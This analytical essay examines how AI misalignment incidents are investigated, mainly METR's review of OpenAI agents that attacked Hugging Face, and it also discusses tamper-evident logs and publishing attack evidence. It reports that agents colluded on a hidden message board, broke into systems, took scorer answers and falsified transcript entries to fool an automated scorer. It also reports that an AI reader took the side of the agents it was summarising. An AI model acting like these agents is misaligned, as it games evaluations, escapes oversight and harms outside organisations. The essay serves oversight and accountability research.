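OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, agrees that many agents already had the right answers and carried on because of the scorer, but it also names "looking up solutions online" as a primary driver of the incident. METR's account is less flattering, since trying to deceive an examiner sounds worse than trying too hard to solve a problem. Hugging Face's evidence doesn't show which motive the agents had, because they might have opened the files of test solutions for either reason. METR could go further because it had the chains of thought, although a model's written reasoning is only indirect evidence of why it acts.

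The two documents also give different impressions of the agents' restraint. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part and describes one that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. It concludes that some ethical boundaries "could remain active". METR reports the same veto but adds that such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI's examples are genuine, but a reader who saw only those would probably overestimate how often agents held back.

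The investigators also found that the attack had lost much of its strength, for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences, before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Hugging Face did not lock out the rest until the following day. METR suspects that some external process killed the agents but doesn't know what it was. OpenAI's infrastructure records might identify it, but the investigators could not search those themselves and had to request data from OpenAI.

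### What they could not check

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because, by its account, agents first gained administrator access that day to the software store they used as a message board. The end date was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This window is sensible for studying the attack itself, but it leaves out related activity. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Even within the window, the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software store and erased the earlier board.

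These limits also kept the investigators from examining OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The agreement did not cover who knew about this or why the information did not reach the people in charge of incident response. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's investigation, the extent of the security breach or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

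The last exclusion matters because OpenAI makes strong claims about safeguards. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software ChatGPT uses. Both claims may be true, but METR did not test them.

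The investigators had no access to the internal research model either, and OpenAI says it had barred even its own researchers from using it. There are obvious safety reasons for that, but without the model, nobody could change one condition at a time to see whether the agents would still attack, or whether they would do something worse. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messaging came from training models to work together. METR heard a similar suggestion from one researcher but had no remit to pursue it.

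METR also did not confirm OpenAI's technical report, which it did not see before publication. OpenAI received six versions of METR's report in August and acknowledged that METR's work "informed its own analysis", so the two reports are not fully independent where they agree. They also contain at least one unexplained difference. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. They may have counted different batches, but nobody was responsible for reconciling the numbers.

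### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. For intellectual property reasons, it also allowed no more than 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to mark them. OpenAI's blog post contains more than a dozen excerpts that the company chose. Outsiders can't tell whether either selection is typical of the 1,300 transcripts.

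METR flagged many redactions where they occurred. For example, it noted that OpenAI had removed some context about how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. That context may be important for anyone trying to explain the agents' behaviour.

The report's first page has what METR calls a redaction summary statement. In it, METR says that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If they had not agreed on an important one, METR would have used the statement to warn readers that something was missing, even if it could not say what. This makes it harder for a developer to quietly remove an inconvenient fact. But METR decides what counts as important, and the statement can't cover evidence that the investigators never saw.

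METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relations with developers and does not want to deter them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because readers could not have discovered it themselves. The disclosure is a reason to trust the report's counts and findings more than its tone. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's emphasis on stolen answers and published their doubts about whether the data was complete. Their praise for OpenAI's openness is harder to interpret, because METR had a reason to be generous.

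### The case for investigators with legal powers

Some commenters argued that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI had editorial control and could decline to invite METR again. They also thought that three people were too few for an incident of this size, and that the agreed dates left out some of the most alarming events, including the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster. In their view, OpenAI got good publicity from an outside investigation without submitting to real scrutiny.

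METR said in a statement quoted by Forlini that OpenAI's cooperation "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI gave the investigators much more data than it had first planned, and without the investigators the public would probably still misunderstand the agents' motive.

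However, METR's investigation doesn't oblige any developer to allow another one. A developer with something worse to hide can choose not to invite investigators, so the public will tend to see investigations of incidents that developers felt able to expose. The critics are right about this, but their complaint is about the arrangement and doesn't make METR's findings wrong.

Several critics want investigations like those of air accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates these accidents and doesn't need a company's permission to do so. It can subpoena records and decides which questions to ask. Manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, and they can propose conclusions. But the board writes the final report, and they can't remove anything from it.

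The board does keep some material secret. The law restricts what it can release from cockpit voice recordings, and it normally has to hear a company's objections before publishing a trade secret. A public agency with similar powers over AI developers might therefore still withhold most chains of thought, but the agency would make that decision, rather than the company under investigation.

Legal powers would also address the worry in METR's footnote, since an agency that can compel access has less need to stay on good terms with a developer. American law keeps the board's conclusions out of civil suits for damages, which encourages companies to cooperate. METR's report has no such protection, and California sued OpenAI less than three months after the report appeared.

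Powers alone would not have been enough in this case. The investigators needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the data had been assembled and an enormous amount of computing to read it. On the last visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute, ten times the original limit. An agency would need its own computing budget and staff who understand these systems.

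### Advisers, annual reviews and incident investigators

OpenAI also employed a more conventional outsider, the security company CrowdStrike, which advised it from the early days of its response. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI said that such advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own network, at Hugging Face and to other third parties. That covers much of what METR left out. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, and OpenAI's blog post doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any. An adviser like this can prevent honest mistakes, but it gives readers much less assurance that nothing was left out, because OpenAI decides what to report.

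METR had tried a broader approach a few months earlier. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their internal models and review confidential evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. METR then wrote each company a private report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

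The report concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which agents pursue their own goals without permission. One METR researcher, David Rein, had worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says he found monitors that were trivial to fool and cloud jobs that no one monitored. He also found that the models, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, were still too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage.

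METR (2026) collected 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results. It rated them by how far the agent exceeded its limits and how much it tried to hide. A collection like this can reveal patterns across companies, which were outside the scope of the August investigation. It can't replace a detailed study of one incident, in which investigators trace who did what and why.

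METR proposed studies of that kind on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR wanted developers to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Outside experts would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, but METR could do neither in August. OpenAI agreed to questions similar to six of those in the proposal, but METR could not ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

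### What developers have put in place since September

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could fix one weakness of the August investigation if they stay long enough to look for incidents the developer has not reported or even noticed.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude. It later had to add a fourth incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. An investigator who arrived in July with a fixed list of incidents would have had no reason to look for it.

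Anthropic has since described its plans in the announcement "An update on independent evaluators". The clearest public evidence of how its terms work in practice comes from three reviews that METR published in the autumn, though none of them investigated a cyberattack.

The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered part of the company's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during publication. They had started before the announcement and expected different terms in future.

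The other two reviews came out on 5 November and were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. This makes its milder statement about OpenAI in August more believable, because METR evidently doesn't use the same reassuring wording every time.

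METR also published conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models it considered were low, but suggests that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public risk report understated how fast the company's work was accelerating.

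Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. In remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. Investigators with wider access can therefore reach better-informed conclusions, but readers have to take more on trust.

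| Arrangement | What the outsiders could use | The developer's power over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and confidential evidence from four companies | Could withhold non-public evidence, no editorial control |
| CrowdStrike at OpenAI, from July | Not fully public | OpenAI reported on the work |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Transcripts, message-board data and interviews | Could redact non-public information |
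| Risk report review at Anthropic, October | One internal report | Could redact or veto the review |
| Research reviews at Anthropic, November | 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact, but METR could say so |

McCandlish also said that the November work was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has kept that promise. A limited search up to early December 2026 found no published terms for OpenAI's embedded evaluators and no incident report by an embedded evaluator at either company.

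## How far can transcripts and logs be trusted?

Investigators inside a developer's offices still depend on the developer's records. A record may not come from the run it is supposed to describe, someone may have changed it, part of it may be missing, or investigators may misread it. The data and methods appendices of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack contain evidence on all four problems. They suggest that the transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did overall, but weaker evidence of exact timing, rare behaviour and motives.

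### Are the transcripts authentic?

Because OpenAI supplied every transcript and message, the investigators could not directly confirm that a file came from a real run. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had.

The best evidence of authenticity is that separate records agree. For 93 of 100 messages picked at random from the agents' message board, METR found the transcript containing the exact action that posted the message. To invent this material, OpenAI would have had to write more than a thousand very long transcripts that agreed with tens of thousands of messages and with whatever Hugging Face had logged, which is very unlikely. Leaving out a few transcripts would have been much easier, so completeness deserves more attention than authenticity.

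Confirming which agent had written a message was harder, because agents could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Agents then began to sign their messages with secret keys, and readers could check each signature against a matching key that the signer had published. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Signatures protect only readers who check them, and METR found one agent that seemed to act on a signed message without checking. The investigators had to trace the writers of unsigned messages through the transcripts, and they concluded that a name usually belonged to a single agent.

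### Did anyone change the records?

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it expects the real number to be somewhat higher. Its search missed some cases, including one in the transcript of the agent that had set up the message board. An earlier search for deception had not found the falsified entries.

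The falsification METR saw was easier to find because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. They didn't seem to be trying to alter their chains of thought, and they often described there what they were doing to the rest of the record. An agent trying to deceive an investigator would have no reason to disclose this.

METR also accepts that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but argues that if this had happened, it would have expected to find some cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. This argument is reasonable for agents that shared their methods on a common board, but would be weaker for a single agent working alone.

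Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR found agents trying to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. However, OpenAI says agents had gained administrator rights over the board's servers by 19 July, and the investigators had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy. They think agents are unlikely to have made important changes, because the agents had little reason to, but they can't rule it out. A copy made a week earlier would have removed most of the doubt.

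### What is missing from the transcripts?

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from points where an agent happened to see the current time, for instance in a web server's reply.

Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with nine entries in between. The method spaces the entries evenly, so it would place the fifth at 10:05. If the first entry was a program that ran for eight minutes, the fifth happened at about 10:09, four minutes later than estimated.

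METR tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test provides little evidence about the method's accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to put the phases of the attack in order, but not always to determine which of two agents discovered something first.

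Most of the transcripts are also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some stop early. In others, a reset of the agent's environment erased the latest entries and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages it had written but did not remember sending. METR first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board, then decided this was too high and lowered its estimate to 3 to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure, so readers can't check the adjustment.

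### What can a sample of 100 messages establish?

Resets and early endings leave gaps within a transcript. METR used its sample of 100 messages, which excluded files, to check whether whole transcripts were missing too. Besides the 93 messages that an AI agent traced to an exact action, it found a likely writer for six more and none for the last one. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so METR probably counted one message twice.)

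In the simplest case, all 100 messages lead back to transcripts in the set, and METR could then say with 95% confidence that agents outside the set wrote no more than about 3% of all messages. If those agents had written 3%, each sampled message would have a 97% chance of coming from inside the set, and the chance that all 100 did would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. If they had written more, that result would be even less likely.

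With a perfect result, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so it would be 1% for 300 messages and 0.1% for 3,000.

The actual result was not quite perfect, so the limits are higher.

| Result for 100 messages | Best estimate of the missing share | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All traced (hypothetical) | 0% | 3.0% |
| Agent not found for one | 1% | 4.7% |
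| Exact action not found for seven | 7% | 12.7% |

METR's figures of "well over 95%" for the agents in its set and a bit over 90% for the share of the board's activity captured in transcripts both fit the best estimates. However, the sample alone shows only that the figures are at least about 95% and 87%. The AI agent may also have matched some messages incorrectly. The six partial matches relied on context such as the writer's name, which another agent could have used.

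The sample measures missing messages, so it can overlook missing agents that posted little. Suppose the set lacked 100 agents that had each posted ten messages. They would have written 1,000 of the board's roughly 63,000 non-file messages, or 1.6%. A sample of 100 messages would include none of theirs about one time in five.

The sample excludes messages sent outside the main board. Agents were using a different board about five hours before the main one existed, and some exchanged files through an outside service or Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication in its software store. METR considered this estimate consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully.

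The investigators also searched their transcripts for other channels and concluded that those channels probably carried a small minority of the relevant messages. But OpenAI had collected most of the transcripts by searching for the main board's name. Agents that used only other channels would probably be missing from the set, so the investigators' search probably undercounted them.

### Can AI agents read the evidence reliably?

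A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work even if each were that length, and many were several times longer. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises, so it delegated most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

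These AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found the material hard. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, when it was an agent's name.

In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second AI reader review the case, and that reader replied that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

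The AI readers' counts also depended on how strictly they defined a behaviour. In one search, they found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In earlier searches with looser criteria, the figure had been around 50%.

METR's most surprising finding, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the test's scorer, also relies partly on this kind of reading. AI readers labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, so most agents had both. When the readers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels in detail, so the percentages are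 rough.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which summarized the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. The investigators also worried that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might make the model more likely to collude with them. They did not notice the model telling any specific lie, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

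A model from another developer might not share these biases, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem, though the model might be less capable at reading them.

The investigators checked the AI readers' work by reading many board messages and selected parts of transcripts. AI readers had flagged most of those parts, and some were chosen at random. This works well for catching false alarms. For example, when METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the AI readers reported ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

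However, checking an AI reader's findings does not reveal what it missed, so someone would also have to read transcripts in which it found nothing. If a person read 100 of these, chosen at random, and also found nothing, then by the same shortcut up to 3% of the rest, or almost 40 transcripts, could still contain missed cases. At 50 hours each, the 100 transcripts would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. A faster method would be to insert known examples into some transcripts and count how many the AI reader finds. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. But without AI, it could not have done a similar investigation in the time it had.

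### How can developers make records harder to alter?

Better records could prevent some of these doubts. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on advice from 23 experts about what to record when someone attacks an AI agent. They recommend keeping a tamper-proof record of everything the agent could see, because some of it may exist only briefly. They also warn that agents may manipulate logs to conceal malicious activity. The paper mainly concerns agents that outsiders have compromised, but they suggest that the same incident descriptions could be useful for cases like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

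No log is completely tamper-proof, but several well-known methods, all based on file hashes, make changes detectable. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one comma produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find another file with the same hash.

In a chained log, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The example below uses invented three-character hashes, though real ones usually have at least 64 characters.

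| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone rewrites entry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agent starts the test | a41 | a41 |
| 2. Agent connects to an outside server | 7c9 | 3f0 |
| 3. Agent stops | e02 | 5bd |

The text of entry 3 is the same in both versions, but its hash is different because the hash also depends on entry 2. Anyone who knows that the last hash should be e02 can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log by recomputing the chain. Deleting entry 2 would also change the last hash. But somebody who controls the whole log could rewrite entry 2, recompute the later hashes and claim that 5bd was always the last hash.

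A trusted timestamp prevents this. The developer sends the last hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. If the service signed e02 at 11:00, the developer can't later pass off a log ending in 5bd as the one it had timestamped. The service receives only the hash, so the developer doesn't have to share confidential transcripts. If the developer gets a timestamp only every hour, an intruder who takes over the log at 11:40 can still rewrite everything since 11:00.

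Hashes can show that a log has changed, but they can't restore the original. For that, an outside party needs to hold a full copy on a system that neither the agents nor the developer can alter. The developer can encrypt the copy so that the outside party can't read it. Someone else should then hold a spare key, in case the developer refuses to hand over its own or claims to have lost it.

If OpenAI had regularly stored copies of the message board in this way, METR could have compared them with the copy of 20 July to see whether anyone had removed messages. The falsified transcript entries are harder to detect because they were already false when OpenAI's system recorded them, and a chain of hashes reveals only later changes. To catch such entries, a developer has to compare the transcripts with a second record made somewhere the agents can't reach, such as on network equipment outside their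 test environment.

### Committing to evidence that must stay secret for now

A developer can also publish the hash of a document that it isn't ready to release, which is called a hash commitment. When the developer publishes the document, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches.

Anthropic could have done this in November 2025 with the names of the roughly 30 organisations that GTG-1002 targeted. The usual method is to attach a long random number to each name before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash a list of large companies and look for matches. Anthropic could then have privately given each organisation its own number. An organisation that later chose to speak publicly could have used the number to show that its name had been on the list from the beginning.

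Anthropic already uses commitments for flaws in other people's software, which matters more as its models get better at finding them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described a new model as "strikingly capable" at computer security tasks and announced a project to use it to help secure critical software. Publishing a flaw before the software's maintainers have fixed it would help attackers, so Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists each finding as a hash. Until the company has notified the maintainers, an entry contains only this hash and a date. More details appear as the disclosure proceeds.

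The dashboard covers flaws discovered between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026, a period that includes the April announcement. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed a hash. An entry dated April 2026 therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic had published the hash by then. A copy of the page that somebody else saved in April, or a timestamp from an independent service, would prove it.

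A commitment with a reliable date proves only that a file has not changed since then, not that the file was true or complete. A developer could write a false account, publish its hash the next day and release the account a year later, and the hash would match. The developer could also commit to ten conflicting accounts and reveal only the most convenient one, so commitments that are never opened are a reason for suspicion.

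Commitments are more useful when a developer makes them automatically, before it knows whether anything has gone wrong. Suppose OpenAI had kept a numbered list of every run in July and published a hash of that list each day. An investigator could later have checked the list against the hashes and chosen runs from it at random. OpenAI could not have secretly removed an embarrassing run afterwards, and METR would not have had to rely on a single message board to estimate what was missing. To find runs that were never listed, investigators would need another source, such as records of how much computing power OpenAI used. Pustozerova and colleagues count the completeness of incident reports among the open research problems.

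## What does publishing indicators, prompts or transcripts give defenders, and what does it risk?

Publishing evidence from an attack can help other organisations defend themselves and help readers check the developer's account. An item may be more useful for one purpose than the other. A list of malicious servers, for example, may be too old to help block attacks but still be enough to show that one happened. The risks also vary by item, so a developer with good reasons to keep its transcripts secret may have none for withholding a server address.

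### Network and file indicators

Government agencies routinely publish indicators in their security advisories, and copying a list of addresses into a report takes little effort. Anthropic published no indicators for GTG-1002 in November 2025. But its September 2026 report included indicators, including attackers' network addresses, domains and Telegram group numbers, for five of the six groups in its cyber case studies.

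Outsiders can check some of the claims in Anthropic's new report. Anyone can look up the domain that one criminal registered to imitate the French national police. Another group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, and each company can search its logs for the addresses Anthropic listed. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained about the report that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". That is too sweeping for this report, though it would have been a fair description of the GTG-1002 report.

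The usual objection to publishing indicators is that they become outdated. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in the September report, is an extreme case. It had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Each new version has a new file hash, so within days a published hash might no longer match the malware the group is using.

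Attackers can replace a file with a new version that has a different hash. This is a good argument against relying on hashes to block attacks, but it hardly affects verification. A company that wants to know whether a group broke in last March needs the hash of the March version, even if the group replaced that version in April. The company also needs to have kept its records from March, which is a reason to publish indicators early.

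A developer may also have few indicators to publish, because the model runs on the developer's own servers and the victim never sees it. But for three of the groups it reported on, Anthropic listed the IP addresses from which the attackers' traffic reached the internet, so a developer can evidently collect some indicators.

False matches are a more serious problem. One criminal in the September report rented ten servers from Amazon, and a cloud company can give a server's address to another customer a week later. A match is therefore weak evidence unless the dates also fit. Anthropic also published the hashtags that one surveillance system tracked, with a warning that they "are not indicators of the actor". A reader who missed the warning might suspect anyone who had used the hashtags.

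Indicators mainly help to establish that an event happened, and sometimes who was behind it, but they provide little evidence about the model. For instance, Anthropic described a network of about 70 fake news sites and published a sample of them with a hosting identifier they share. Outsiders can use the identifier to check that the sites belong together, but not that Claude wrote the articles.

### Techniques and prompts

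Descriptions of techniques stay useful for longer than indicators because attackers change their methods less often than their servers. Such descriptions are also the easiest evidence to publish without exposing a victim. But they are better for judging how new an operation was than for confirming that it took place.

Anthropic has published an analysis of the techniques used by 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was offensive tooling, such as writing malware, which accounted for 67.3% of the accounts (560), according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This total can help defenders decide what to prepare for, but nobody outside Anthropic can check how it classified any of the 560 accounts.

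A report that describes a technique in too much detail gives attackers instructions for using it. In the September report, Anthropic disclosed that a lone hacktivist had used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. It mentioned that the flaw involved re-installing WordPress but left out the steps. Site owners now know to look for unfamiliar administrator accounts, but even this short description gives skilled attackers a hint about where to look for the flaw.

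Prompts are better evidence than indicators of what the model did and how closely people directed it. The September report contains snippets of prompts and malicious code, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. These show what kind of help the attackers wanted. But they can't support a claim about how autonomously the model worked, because Anthropic chose them, and readers would also need the prompts it left out to work out how much people did.

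The main danger of publishing prompts is that they may contain a jailbreak, wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. So a developer can't assume that a jailbreak is safe to publish just because it has fixed its own model.

But most prompts in an attack are not jailbreaks. Attackers would learn nothing from a published instruction to list the open ports on a server. A developer can also describe a jailbreak in general terms, as Anthropic did when it wrote that GTG-1002's operators had pretended to work for security firms.

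A model's output is sometimes already public. In an operation involving Russian state media, Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly. Readers can find such posts themselves, which makes influence operations easier to check than most break-ins. They still have to trust Anthropic that Claude wrote the text first, because a company could produce the same match by copying the post into its report. A hash commitment dated before the post appeared would remove that doubt.

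### Transcripts and chains of thought

A complete set of transcripts is the best evidence that a model was involved and of how much it did alone, but it is also the riskiest thing to publish. GTG-20006 stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa, and a transcript of a theft like that could contain some of the records. An editor can remove personal details from a page of text fairly reliably, but would probably miss a few in a million tokens.

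Transcripts can also expose customers who had nothing to do with the attack. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's paid account. His software switched between keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. Anthropic would have to separate his requests from theirs before publishing records from these accounts, and a mistake could reveal a customer's business or leave out part of the attack.

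Most defenders would gain little if developers published full transcripts. A hospital protecting itself needs the attackers' addresses and methods, which fit on a few pages. The transcripts are mainly useful to people who study or investigate AI agents, and those people can read them under confidentiality, as METR did at OpenAI.

Chains of thought have a narrower use. They can suggest why an agent acted and whether it recognised that it was taking part in an attack. Other developers could use published examples to improve the systems that monitor their own agents. But chains of thought may reveal how a company trained its model, so developers treat them as trade secrets.

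### Detection methods and victims' names

Developers have a strong reason to keep their detection rules secret. GTG-20006 automated the work of evading security products, and similar attackers would presumably automate evading Anthropic's detection rules if Anthropic published them. Anthropic describes its improvements only in general terms, such as updated classifiers for the highest-risk actors.

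However, readers can't judge how many operations a developer misses without knowing how it searches for them. The developer could help readers without publishing its detection rules by reporting how many accounts its systems flagged, how many of those its staff confirmed as malicious, and how long each operation ran before detection.

A developer can also name the source of a tip. Anthropic credited OpenAI with a tip that led it to an influence operation in Kenya, and a research project called All Eyes on Wagner with a tip about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Either source could contradict Anthropic if it had misdescribed the tip.

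A victim's name is often the most useful detail for corroboration, because the victim has its own records. Anthropic left most of the cyber victims in its September report unnamed, including an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records and an energy company whose attackers claimed they could control the car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic presented this control as the attackers' claim, and only the energy company can say whether it was true.

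Naming a victim without its consent can bring lawsuits and further attacks, and would make other victims less willing to cooperate. The argument against naming is weaker when the attackers have already exposed the victim. The criminals in the September report put one technology company's data on a public website to force it to pay. A developer could ask each victim for permission and publish how many agreed, refused or did not reply.

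| Evidence | What it helps to check | Use to defenders | What it may expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network and file indicators | That the event happened; sometimes who was behind it | Searching old logs; blocking attacks for a short time | Live investigations; later users of the same addresses |
| Techniques | How new the operation was | Preparing defences | Working methods, if too detailed |
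| Prompts | Model involvement; part of the autonomy claim | Recognising similar misuse on other AI services | Jailbreaks; users' privacy |
| Full transcripts | Model involvement and autonomy | Detailed study of an attack | Victims' data; innocent customers; working attack code |
| Chains of thought | Why an agent acted | Better monitoring of agents | Trade secrets |
| Detection methods | How many cases the developer may have missed | Better detection at other developers | Ways to avoid detection |
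| Victims' names | That the event happened, and the damage | Warning customers and partners | Victims; live investigations |

### What four companies publish

The table below uses roughly the same list to compare one publication or set of publications from each of four companies. The comparison is rough because the publications are of different kinds. Google's is the congressional testimony of the head of its threat intelligence group, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026). Microsoft's is its February 2024 report, which is much older than the others.

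| Item | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI on Hugging Face, August 2026 | Google, June 2026 | Microsoft, February 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicators | For five of six cyber groups | Main outside account not identified | None | No network addresses |
| Techniques | Detailed | Detailed | Summarized | Detailed |
| Prompts | Snippets | Instructions to its agents left out | Described | Described |
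| Chains of thought | None in the cyber cases | More than a dozen excerpts | None | None |
| Detection | General terms | Dates of alerts, including one that staff dismissed | General terms | General terms |
| Victims | Mostly unnamed | Hugging Face named | Unnamed | Unnamed |

Anthropic's reporting has changed since late 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls the September report the company's most detailed account of misuse. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, lists one group label for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for the September one, though it omits at least two. The September report is easier to check because it includes indicators, not because it covers more cases.

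The change is incomplete because Anthropic published no indicators for one of the six cyber groups, GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic disclosed that two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province and that one had been an intern at the security company Sangfor. Those details might help the university or Sangfor identify someone, but the targeted organisations cannot use them to search their systems for signs of an attack.

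Anthropic also still gives no indicators for GTG-1002, ten months after its first report on the group. The September cyber section refers to a previously reported group as "GTG-10002", apparently the same group with an extra zero. This small inconsistency could confuse researchers who search for cases by label.

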